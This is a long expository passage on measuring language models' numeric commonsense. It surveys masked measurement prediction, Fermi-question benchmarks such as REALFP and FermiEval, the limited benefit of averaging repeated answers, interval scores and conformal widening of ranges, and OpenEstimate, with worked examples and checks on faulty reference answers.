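If the tester hides only the number, the unit that remains can change the model's answer. *Masked Measurement Prediction* gave an ordinary masked model the sentence "Alex Honnold climbed for …" with different units after the gap. The model predicted 200 before "meters", 20 before "kilometers" and 3 before "inches". It also predicted 200 before "ft" but 20 before "feet". Some variation is reasonable, since people don't use inches for long climbs, but "ft" and "feet" are the same unit, so that difference can't come from knowledge about climbing. A tester can find such cases by asking for the same quantity in several units and converting the answers to one unit.

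Masked measurement prediction hides both the number and the unit. The model first predicts the dimension, such as length or time, then the unit and the value. The data are 919,237 Wikipedia sentences in which editors had marked a measurement for automatic conversion. The researchers converted all values to standard units before calculating the LMAE.

With a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the main model had an LMAE of 0.515, so its predictions were typically off by a factor of 3.3. Freezing RoBERTa and training only the output layers raised the LMAE to 1.37, or a factor of 23. Always answering the median gave 1.97. A variant given the correct dimension and unit reached 0.40. Its errors were smallest for speeds, at 0.19, and largest for masses, at 0.55.

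Three annotators with scientific backgrounds worked together on 90 of the sentences. The researchers compared the annotators' answers with those of this variant, which had to predict the dimension and unit itself.

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dimension | 87 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Correct unit, given the correct dimension | 75 of 87 | 37 of 80 |
| Closer to the true value | 63 of 80 | 17 of 80 |

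These results don't show that the model knew everyday quantities better than people. It had trained on more than 700,000 sentences from the same source, so it had learned which units Wikipedia's editors use for which subjects. Someone who writes metres where the editor wrote feet gets the unit wrong without misjudging the length.

Many of the sentences also require specialist knowledge. One gives the speed of Kurt Busch, a racing driver. The annotators thought he was a runner and answered 10 metres per second, while the model answered 64 and the true value was 75. The annotators did better on the weight of a magpie, answering 200 grams when the true value was 218 and the model answered 49. The magpie's weight is much closer to numeric commonsense, but the test counts both sentences equally.

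### Knowledge of a genre or of the world

People don't know a share price hidden from a sentence unless they follow the company, so it isn't commonsense knowledge. A model can still come close if it has learned what share prices usually look like in financial news. Several results suggest that this knowledge of the genre explains much of models' performance on running text.

The first comes from a version of BERT that Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained from scratch on financial news instead of the general text BERT normally learns from. With DExp, it reached an exponent accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 74.6% for the usual BERT. Most of the performance therefore didn't depend on text outside financial news.

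Models also use the other numbers in the passage. For example, a model can estimate today's share price from yesterday's if the article mentions it. When Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick hid all the other numbers, the exponent accuracy of BERT with DExp fell from 74.6% to 62.2%, and its LMAE rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format, since a version trained without access to the other numbers scored 66.5%.

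Thawani and colleagues also tested their models on 510 everyday facts that people had written down to solve Fermi questions, such as the volume of a tennis ball, with the numbers hidden. After training on financial news, the DExp model got the power of ten right for 32% of them. Its LMAE was 2.13, which means its answers were typically off by a factor of about 135. On news, it was usually within a factor of about 3. Some of the difference may come from values below 1, which the training data didn't contain, but the size of the gap shows that the model has not learned quantities in general.

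Training can have the same effect in tests about everyday objects. In *NumGPT*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2021) generated questions such as "How many grams are 2 eggs?" and had models judge whether an answer was right. For two eggs, they accepted anything from 70 to 140 grams. Their model, which represents a number's leading digits and power of ten separately, scored 97% after training only on the task's examples, so it can't have learned from general text what an egg weighs. The same 20 objects appeared in the 16,000 training examples and the 4,000 test examples, so the model could learn each object's range during training. A test with new objects would show whether it had learned anything more general.

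Jin and colleagues also illustrate a useful check for models without such training. They plotted an earlier model's confidence in different weights for an egg, and it jumped up and down between neighbouring values. If a model has learned roughly what an egg weighs, its confidence in 61 grams should be close to its confidence in 62. Round numbers such as 60 may stand out because people write them more often, but other large jumps suggest that the model is responding to the digits.

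To find test questions about everyday quantities in ordinary text, a tester can hide all the numbers in a sentence and ask several people to estimate one of them. If most of their estimates are within a factor of about three of the true value, the sentence is probably a fair test of numeric commonsense. "The suitcase weighed … kilograms" would probably pass, but "The shares closed at … dollars" would not.

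## Asking for an estimate outright with Fermi questions

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that is impractical to measure or calculate exactly, such as the number of dump trucks needed to carry away Mount Everest. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who could make good estimates from very little data. To answer one, a person breaks the unknown quantity into smaller ones, recalls or guesses a value for each, and combines the values with arithmetic. For Everest, they could divide the volume of the mountain by the volume of a truckload. Kalyan and colleagues suggest another method, which is to work out the number of trucks for Mount Rainier and multiply it by the number of Rainiers that would fit into Everest.

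A wrong answer can come from a wrong value, an unsuitable way of breaking down the problem or a slip in the arithmetic, and the final number doesn't show which. Many questions also need facts that few people know, such as the surface area of the Earth. A low score on Fermi questions therefore doesn't show on its own that a model lacks numeric commonsense.

### How one wrong value carries through

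One of the questions that Kalyan and colleagues collected in their REALFP dataset asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The reference answer comes from three values:

7 days × 18 litres per student per day × 516 students = 65,016 litres

Suppose a model does the same calculation but takes 180 litres per student, which is closer to what a person uses at home. It gets 650,160 litres. The breakdown and the arithmetic are sound, but the answer is ten times too high, just like the remembered value, and its Fermi score is 0.67. Because the calculation multiplies the values, their log errors add. If the model also assumes ten times too many students, its answer is 100 times too high. If it instead assumes a tenth of the correct number, the two errors cancel and the answer is correct even though both values are wrong.

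Errors do cancel in practice. *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou et al., 2023) reproduces GPT-3.5's answer to how many jelly beans fill a bucket. The reference solution divides a 19-litre bucket by a 3.4-millilitre bean to get 5,583. GPT-3.5 used a 5-litre bucket and a 1-millilitre bean and got 5,000. Both volumes are less than a third of the reference values, but the answer is only 10% lower.

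T5, an older language model that Kalyan and colleagues tested, also divided the bucket's volume by the bean's. But it assumed the bucket held 0.14 litres and the bean took up 14 millilitres, so it answered 10. On another question, it estimated the number of people in the air over Europe by multiplying 10,000 airborne people by "around 10 stations in Europe". The calculation makes no sense, but the result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090 and scored 0.98.

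A newer example comes from Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), a set of test runs for a planned Fermi benchmark. An unnamed model had to estimate what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's production of concrete would fill. The reference solution uses about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year and 350 kg of cement per cubic metre of concrete, which gives enough concrete to fill about 0.28% of the canyon. The model's estimate of the canyon's volume was within about 10% of the official figure. But it put the world's annual concrete production at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes, roughly the weight of the cement alone. Cement is only about a seventh of concrete by weight, and the model's answer was about six times too low.

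### What REALFP contains

REALFP has 928 questions from websites, quizzes and science competitions. Kalyan and colleagues split them into 185 for training, 185 for validation and 558 for testing, although Rahgouy and colleagues found only 125 validation questions in the released files. Each question has a reference answer in standard units, some supporting facts, and a short program that calculates the answer from the facts. A typical program combines two smaller quantities, but 176 questions need more, up to ten.

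The questions and answers come from the original sources, and experts added the facts and programs. Kalyan and colleagues warn that some of the supporting values are inaccurate, and that the values depend on the annotator's life experience and on what was available online. They add that each solution is only one possible approach and that the questions are strongly centred on the United States.

In the school question, the annotator assumed 516 students and counted all seven days of the week. With five school days, the answer would be 46,440 litres, which is 29% lower but still gets a Fermi score of 0.95. Someone who assumed a village school with 50 students would lose a third of the points even though their reasoning was sound.

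A model that answers 65,016 litres has probably seen the item in training, because it is very unlikely to arrive at that exact number independently. REALFP has been public since 2021, so a tester should check for memorisation by counting how often a model's answer matches an arbitrary-looking reference answer to three or more digits.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on REALFP with prompts at three levels of detail. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports a May 2026 rerun with a newer model, identified only as "a frontier LLM". There seem to be no published REALFP scores for a named leading model from 2026.

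| Tested by | Model | Average Fermi score |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyan and colleagues, 2021 | T5, fine-tuned | 0.21 |
| Kalyan and colleagues, 2021 | Always 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Kalyan and colleagues, 2021 | Regression network, fine-tuned | 0.32 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.22 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 0.29 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40–0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3 70B | 0.44–0.47 |
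| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47–0.50 |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Unnamed frontier model | 0.61 |

The regression network predicts a number from BERT's representation of the question without breaking the question into parts. Its score of 0.32 is therefore a useful baseline, because it suggests how well a model can do by learning which kinds of question have large answers.

GPT-4 scored 0.22 in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.47 to 0.50 in 2025, but the tests used different procedures as well as different versions of the model. Rahgouy and colleagues scored direct answers, while Liu and colleagues took the number from a paragraph of text and asked again up to ten times if the reply didn't contain one. A model that replies without a number loses all the points for that item unless the tester asks again, so testers should report how many replies had no number.

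The question sets also differ slightly. Sentinel scored 557 test questions, while Liu and colleagues used 556 after dropping two with inaccurate reference answers.

In the 2026 rerun, the mean score was 0.606 and the median 0.737. A score of 0.737 corresponds to an error of about a factor of six, so half of the answers were at least that close. The mean is lower because some answers scored close to zero. The results also varied with the size of the reference answer:

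| Reference answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

Several things could explain the low score for answers below 1. Many of these answers are probably fractions or small measurements, which are easy to give in the wrong unit. If a model answers "5" for 5% when the reference answer is 0.05, it is two orders of magnitude off and scores 0.33. Some reference answers may also be impossible to score. Fortuna and Bertalanič could use only 529 of the 557 questions because the other 28 did not have a positive, finite number as the answer. Any zeros or negative numbers among those 28 answers would fall into the group below 1.

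The number of steps in the annotator's solution made almost no difference. The average was 0.608 for questions with one or two steps and 0.602 for those with five or more. Extra steps may not have lowered the average much because the model used a shorter route than the annotator, or because errors in different values cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues found that models do better on clearly worded questions. They had GPT-3.5 sort the questions into 252 that were clear, neutral and concise, and 304 that were not. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the clear questions and 0.35 on the rest. The published scores for GPT-4 Turbo are 0.57 and 0.50, but its overall score is also 0.50, so the three figures can't all be right. The score on the less clear questions matches the overall score at every prompt level for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the researchers probably entered the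 overall scores by mistake. Working back from the overall score gives GPT-4 Turbo about 0.44 on the less clear questions. A tester can catch such mistakes by checking that the overall score equals the weighted average of the groups.

### Separating recall from calculation

Rahgouy and colleagues also gave the models the annotators' supporting facts with each question. GPT-4's score rose from 0.22 to 0.66, and GPT-3.5's from 0.29 to 0.72. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic once they had the right values. When the prompt mixed these facts with irrelevant ones, GPT-4's score fell to 0.55 and GPT-3.5's to 0.46.

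The models improve partly because the facts supply knowledge they lacked and partly because the facts show how the annotator broke the question down and what the annotator assumed, such as there being 516 students. Asking for each quantity on its own, such as how much water a student uses at school in a day, tests everyday knowledge more directly.

### Science Olympiad questions

The Science Olympiad, a competition for school students, is another source of Fermi questions. For *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 of these questions from a public collection to build FermiEval, which tests the ranges that models state. They used half for training and half for testing. The answer key gives only powers of ten, so it lists the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania as 13, meaning 10^13.

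That answer appears to be wrong. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 km², and a penny is 19 mm wide. Covering the state with pennies in a square grid would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ of them, 33 times the reference answer. A model that gave this estimate would get a Fermi score of only 0.49.

Testers also need to know how the answer key rounds values. The key gives 10³ newtons for the force on a tennis ball served at 120 mph. A 58-gram ball that stays on the racket for five milliseconds experiences an average force of about 620 newtons. The nearest power of ten on a log scale is 10³, but 620 in scientific notation is 6.2 × 10², so exponent accuracy would count this estimate as wrong.

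*Beyond Guesswork* (Abate, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the exact power of ten for about 60% of 158 such questions, and GPT-4o for about 57%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a company blog post that the company's own AI system wrote and analysed. The sampling error is also about 8 points either way, so the two models may be equally good.

### Fifteen small models and 2.51 million answers

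Fortuna and Bertalanič published a much larger study in 2026, with 2.51 million answers to the 529 usable REALFP questions. The answers came from 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most models answered each question about 350 times.

The study didn't include frontier models, so its results shouldn't be applied to them. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking modes and told each model to write its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer. The same models might do considerably better if they could work through the question first. The researchers tested six of the models with two versions of the prompt, and the average capped error was 0.20 orders of magnitude lower with the version that included instructions to break the question into factors.

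The share of answers within half an order of magnitude of the reference ranged from 12% for Llama-3.1-8B to 34% for gpt-oss-20b. Depending on the model, 30–63% of answers were off by more than a factor of 100. On 500 Science Olympiad questions, the models got 15–46% within half an order of magnitude.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from too high to too low at about 2 million. For Qwen3-14B, the line fitted to the errors implies an estimate of about 3,000 when the true answer is 100, and about 400 million when the true answer is 10 billion.

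This compression can be reasonable. Someone with only a rough idea of a quantity is right to avoid extreme answers, and will then tend to guess too low on the largest quantities and too high on the smallest. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted a correction that improves a model's estimates. It moved the estimates even closer together, so spreading them out to undo the compression would probably have made them worse. On the Science Olympiad questions, two of the more accurate models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B, showed almost no compression.

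### Why thirty answers are worth little more than one

Averaging many answers helps if some are too high and others too low. To check this, Fortuna and Bertalanič split each answer's log error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the question and a random part. Suppose a model answers the school question three times, with log errors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The shared error is 1.0, and the random parts are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Averaging the logarithms of the answers removes the random parts, but the result is still ten times too high.

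Over a whole benchmark, A is the variance of the shared error from question to question, and B is the average variance of the random part within a question. The shared proportion is

ρ = A / (A + B).

The median model had a shared proportion of 0.906. The number of independent answers that would be as accurate as N actual ones is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), so for thirty answers it is

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10.

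Measured by squared error, even an unlimited number of answers would be worth only about 1.10 independent answers (1/0.906). Averaging thirty answers reduced the capped log error by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% in the best case. If the answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors in the thirty answers were practically uncorrelated. The answers were independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong value. Close agreement between repeated answers therefore shows that a model is consistent, but doesn't show that its answers are accurate.

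Making the answers more varied did not solve the problem. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models spread the answers out about four times as much, but changed the error of the averaged answer by about 1% at most. A low shared proportion can also be misleading, because adding random noise to a model's answers lowers the proportion without improving the average. A tester should check that A itself has fallen and that the averaged answer has improved.

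Averaging can help more on questions where a model's answers vary widely. One example is *MARBLES*, a set of 15 questions about filling containers. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) found that the median of 30 answers had the lowest error on this set.

### Debate, mixed teams and a calculator

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let teams of five copies of the same model see each other's answers and revise their own twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. The average capped error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for a single answer, 2.251 for the average of five, and 2.233 after the debate. The error after the debate was 2.1% lower than for a single answer, but the debate required fifteen times as many generated answers. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much, so the gain probably came from the extra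 attempts and not from the debate.

In 22.5% of the teams, a program error gave a model the wrong version of a teammate's number during the debate. Leaving those teams out did not change the result for teams made up of copies of the same model, but it did change the results for teams of different models, so the researchers drew no conclusion about debate in mixed teams.

Averaging the answers of different models, without debate, helped somewhat more. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had a 6.6% lower error than the average of the five single-model teams. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. Different models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, so a weaker model's errors usually don't differ enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

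In another test, the models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them. These models chose several values badly, so the results were less accurate than their direct guesses. The average capped error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers more than 100 times off rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

T5 showed a similar pattern in 2021. When Kalyan and colleagues gave it only the question, its direct answers scored 0.21 and its calculated answers scored 0.04 at best. When they also supplied the right facts, its direct answers scored 0.18 and its calculated answers 0.36. Breaking a question down helps only if the model has good values to put into the calculation.

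### Checking the reference answer before blaming the model

When many models make the same error, the reference answer may be at fault. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged the 29 of 529 questions (5.5%) on which the models largely agreed with each other but were at least 1.5 orders of magnitude away from the reference answer. The researchers could independently check the value for four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 lowered the median log error from 1.86 to 1.78, so faulty reference answers explain little of these models' error.

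The flagged share can be lower or higher than the share of reference answers that are wrong. The method misses a faulty answer if the models disagree with each other or make the same mistake as the annotator, and it can flag a correct answer if the models share a misconception. Faulty answers matter more when the models are better. A perfect model loses half the points for an item if the reference answer is off by 1.5 orders of magnitude, so if 5.5% of items had such an error, its average score would be about 0.97. That loss is small compared with the gap between 0.606 and 1, but it could change the order of two good models.

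One REALFP item, which Rahgouy and colleagues reproduce, asks how densely populated the Earth would be if everyone who ever lived came back to life. The supporting facts are 7.2 billion people alive today, 55 million deaths a year, 120,000 years of human history and a surface area of 510 million km². These give 6.6 trillion dead people and a density of about 13,000 people per km². But the population was tiny for most of that time, and demographers usually put the number of people ever born at a little over 100 billion, which gives about 200 people per km². A model that used the better figure would seem about 60 times too low and would score about 0.4. The annotator also counted the oceans as living space, though a sensible reader might count only land.

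For each low score, Sentinel asks reviewers to choose one of four explanations: the model is wrong, the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the answers differ because of a calculation, structure or formatting error. To decide, a tester can first rerun the annotator's calculation to check that it gives the stored answer in the stated unit, then look up each value in an independent source. The lookup is quick for the Grand Canyon question because its reference solution names a source for both the cement production and the canyon's volume.

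The tester should then look for hidden assumptions, especially a present-day rate applied to the past. For example, the REALFP answer for the number of cigarettes ever smoked multiplies current yearly sales by 157 years. If sales had grown steadily from zero, the total would be half as large. This difference lowers a model's Fermi score by only 0.10, but the same kind of assumption makes the population answer useless. If the values and assumptions are sound, estimating the quantity in a different way can reveal a remaining mistake.

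Checking only the low scores makes the corrected score too high, because it finds the faulty reference answers that lower the model's score but misses those that match its mistakes. It is fairer to check a random sample of all the items before looking at any model's answers.

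## Asking for a range instead of a single number

If a model answers "20 kg" when someone asks how much a dog weighs, the answer doesn't show how much dogs differ or how sure the model is. A range such as "4 to 45 kg" can express either of these.

### Dogs that differ and a value the model doesn't know

A question about real variation would be "Between which two masses do the middle 90% of adult pet dogs fall?" Even someone with perfect knowledge would give a wide range, because dogs vary in mass. A question about uncertainty would be "What is the average mass of adult pet dogs in the United States? Give a range that you are 90% sure contains it." Someone with perfect knowledge could narrow this range to a single number.

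"Give a 90% range for the mass of a dog" could mean a range for the average mass or a range that covers 90% of individual dogs, so the prompt has to say which. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) ask for uncertainty about a population's average and tell the model to leave out "the variation across individual observations". If a model describes the variation across individuals instead, its ranges will be very wide and nearly all will contain the average.

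The two kinds of range also need different scoring. A tester can check a range that describes variation by counting how many real dogs fall inside it. A range that expresses uncertainty either contains the true value or misses it, so the tester needs many items to judge the model.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know how much lifespans vary, using a set of questions called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at death. The model then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true probability for any guess.

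The 11 models gave an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. The five reasoning models did much better than the others. Their stated probabilities averaged 53.5% and the true ones 54.2%, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would achieve. Claude Haiku 3 gave 79.8% on average, when the true figure was 53.0%. The life tables may have been in the models' training data, so these results may not carry over to less documented kinds of variation.

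### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. A model is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated confidence level, for example if about 90% of its 90% ranges contain the true value. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

Coverage alone is a poor score because an enormous range always contains the truth. A model could give a range of a milligram to a million tonnes for the weight of every animal. It could even reach exactly 90% coverage by giving that range for nine animals and a tiny range that misses the true weight for the tenth.

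The interval score, also called the Winkler score, therefore charges for width as well as for misses. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the share of ranges that may miss (0.1 for a 90% range), then

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside the range.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, 2/α is 20. When the quantities differ greatly in size, the tester should apply the formula to their logarithms, or the largest quantities will dominate the average. For example, a true value of about 3,200 becomes 3.5 in base-10 logarithms.

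| 90% range | In logarithms | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 |
| 10 to 10,000 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ | −10 to 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Because of the factor 2/α, a model gets the best expected score by giving its honest range. If it raises the lower bound of a 90% range by 0.1, the width shrinks by 0.1, but the penalty grows by 20 × 0.1 = 2 if the truth lies below the bound. The reduction in width equals the expected increase in the penalty when the probability of a truth below the bound is 5%. The same holds at the top, so the best range leaves 5% on each side and has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

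When the true value falls outside the range, the interval score adds a penalty equal to the distance of the miss times a factor that depends on the confidence level. The factor is 200 for a 99% range, so testers shouldn't compare scores across confidence levels. A range can't start at zero on a log scale, so the prompt should ask for a lower bound above zero.

### FermiEval

For FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues asked models for ranges on 500 Science Olympiad test questions, at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The models gave both bounds as whole powers of ten, in replies of fewer than 256 tokens. The main results come from three models that are now outdated: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in the text and Grok-4 fast in the results table.

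The 99% ranges contained the reference answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's ranges did so 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The misses were also large. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at the 99% level was 237.6. If the scores use powers of ten, as the prompts do, then when its ranges missed the answer, they missed by roughly three orders of magnitude on average, though a few extreme questions may account for much of that. Some of the misses are probably due to errors in the answer key, as with the question about how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania.

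Epstein and colleagues attribute the flat coverage to a "perception tunnel". In their theory, the model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but bases each range on only a random slice of it. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 0.99 × 65%, or 64%, and a 90% range covers 59%. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's results, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model gives much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt specifies.

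The theory also implies a remedy. To get a 90% range, the tester asks the model for a range many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works if the theory is true, but they report no experiment. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results give reason for doubt, because their models' repeated estimates clustered around the same wrong value.

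Another method takes GPT-4o-mini's own probabilities for each power of ten and collects the most likely powers until their probabilities add up to the required level. At the 90% level, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3. The extra coverage evidently came with much wider ranges or more distant misses.

### Widening ranges with past errors

Conformal adjustment corrects a model's ranges using its errors on questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues used 500 training questions. For 90% ranges, the steps are:

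1. For each training question, calculate how far the true value lies outside the model's range. If it lies inside, the result is minus the distance to the nearer bound.
2. Sort the 500 results and take the 451st smallest, because 90% of 501 is 450.9.
3. Subtract this number from the lower bound of every new range and add it to the upper bound.

If the number is 2, the range from 2 to 3 in the earlier example becomes 0 to 5. It now contains the true value of 3.5, and its score improves from 11 to 5.

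The adjusted ranges have at least a 90% chance of containing the truth, provided the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. If the adjustment was learned on Fermi questions, this guarantee does not apply to questions about the masses of dogs. At high coverage levels, the adjustment also depends on only a few of the largest errors. With 500 questions, it is the fifth-largest error for 99% ranges and the largest for 99.8% ranges.

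On FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the stated levels and lowered the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. The paper's abstract reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level. Even after the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini scored 109 at that level, the same score as a range that contains the true value but spans 109 orders of magnitude.

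Epstein and colleagues report no trivial baseline, but they mention that the vast majority of answers lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Giving that range for every question would score 60 plus the penalties for the few answers outside it, so the adjusted models may not do much better. A tester can compute a proper baseline for 90% ranges by answering every question with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training answers.

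In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) multiply each range's width by a factor learned from past errors, then extend the new range by that amount on both sides of the estimate. Adding the same amount to every range would make no sense when one answer is a percentage and another a salary. Their factors were typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as making the ranges 2 to 5 times wider. Their formula makes the ranges 4 to 10 times wider, because it applies the multiplied width on each side.

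They also recommend at least 15 past examples, which is too few for a 95% range. With 15, even adjusting the range by the largest past error guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or about 94%. A tester needs at least 19 examples for 95% ranges and 99 for 99% ranges. The adjustment adds no knowledge of the subject, so coverage before the adjustment is the fair measure of the model.

### OpenEstimate

Renda and colleagues wanted questions whose answers a model could not have memorised. They started from three large datasets: Glassdoor's job listings, PitchBook's records of company funding, and NHANES, a US health survey. A program chose up to three conditions at random, kept the records that met them, and calculated an average. One example is the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression, and have cholesterol above a certain level.

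Probably nobody has published that number, but a model can estimate it from facts about weight and diabetes. The program keeps a statistic only if enough records remain and the conditions shift the average noticeably. This produced 178 statistics: 43 from Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook and 74 from NHANES. Nineteen have no conditions, and some of those may well appear in a model's training data.

Few of these statistics are numeric commonsense, but the method would also work for everyday quantities. For example, a tester with a vet's records could ask a model for the average weight of neutered dogs over eight years old that live in flats.

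The model answers with a probability distribution, choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and giving its parameters. Lognormal parameters are on a natural-log scale, which makes mistakes easy. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 for a median of $30 actually gives a median of about $10 trillion. A tester can find such errors by converting each distribution's median back to the original unit.

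The baseline is an estimate from a few records (five patients, for example) picked at random from those that meet the same conditions. The table shows how often o4-mini, one of the six models, came closer to the true value than this baseline. For the last column, the researchers combined o4-mini's distribution with the five records and compared the result with the five records alone.

| Dataset | Beats 5 records | Beats 30 records | Model plus 5 records beats 5 records |
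|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| PitchBook | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| NHANES | 74% | 38% | 70% |

The model's knowledge was thus about as useful as a few records, and more useful combined with data than alone. On PitchBook, 30 records were no harder to beat than five, perhaps because a few huge investments dominate the averages and a small sample usually misses them.

Most models had an average error no lower than that of estimates based on five records. But Renda and colleagues average the errors within a dataset before dividing by the baseline's error, so statistics with large values affect the result most. The win rates in the table avoid this problem.

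The researchers scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Cramér distance between the stated distribution and the single true value. Distributions score better when they are narrow and close to the true value. The results below are relative to the five-record baseline, so 1 means equally good and lower is better. o4-mini scored 1.01 on PitchBook, 1.17 on NHANES and 2.42 on Glassdoor. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.17 on NHANES, and the researchers found that it had misread units.

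All the models tended to overestimate. Their distributions were too narrow for PitchBook and NHANES but too wide for Glassdoor. Changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

### Results from 2026

Hobor and colleagues asked 11 newer models for 95% ranges on 400 similar statistics. Coverage was between 9% and 44%. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future numbers, such as the year's silver shortage. The models could search a collection of news articles.

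| Study | Model | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20.0% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |

Every model was overconfident, but the degree depended heavily on the questions. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, and in the second its coverage was between 65% and 73% when it had background information but no search. Some of the low coverage in the first study may come from vague questions. One asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cut-off, so even a model that knows a lot about Germans could give a range that excludes the correct answer.

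The studies also disagree about whether more reasoning effort helps. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit, whereas Qin and Andriushchenko found that it raised Opus 4.5's coverage by 7 points but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

Stating the confidence level in the prompt helped. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without saying "90%", GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its interval score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

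Unanswered questions can make a model look better than it is. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of Hobor and colleagues' questions, mostly because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. Its median percentage error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered everything, and the error was 24.2%. A tester should compare models only on questions that all of them answered, and report how many each one left unanswered.

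It also helps to separate ranges that miss the true value because they are too narrow from those centred in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) tested 12 models on estimating causal effects from data. Of their 95% ranges that missed, 72% were centred about right but too narrow. Widening such a range modestly fixes it, but a range in the wrong place has to be widened so much that it becomes useless.

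There seem to be no published coverage results for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Checks that need no reference answer

A model's estimates can contradict each other, and a tester can detect this without knowing the true values. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (July 2026), DanRKAlex asked six models how many species various groups of birds contain. Biologists sort species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can't have more species than its family. DanRKAlex asked each question in a separate session so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

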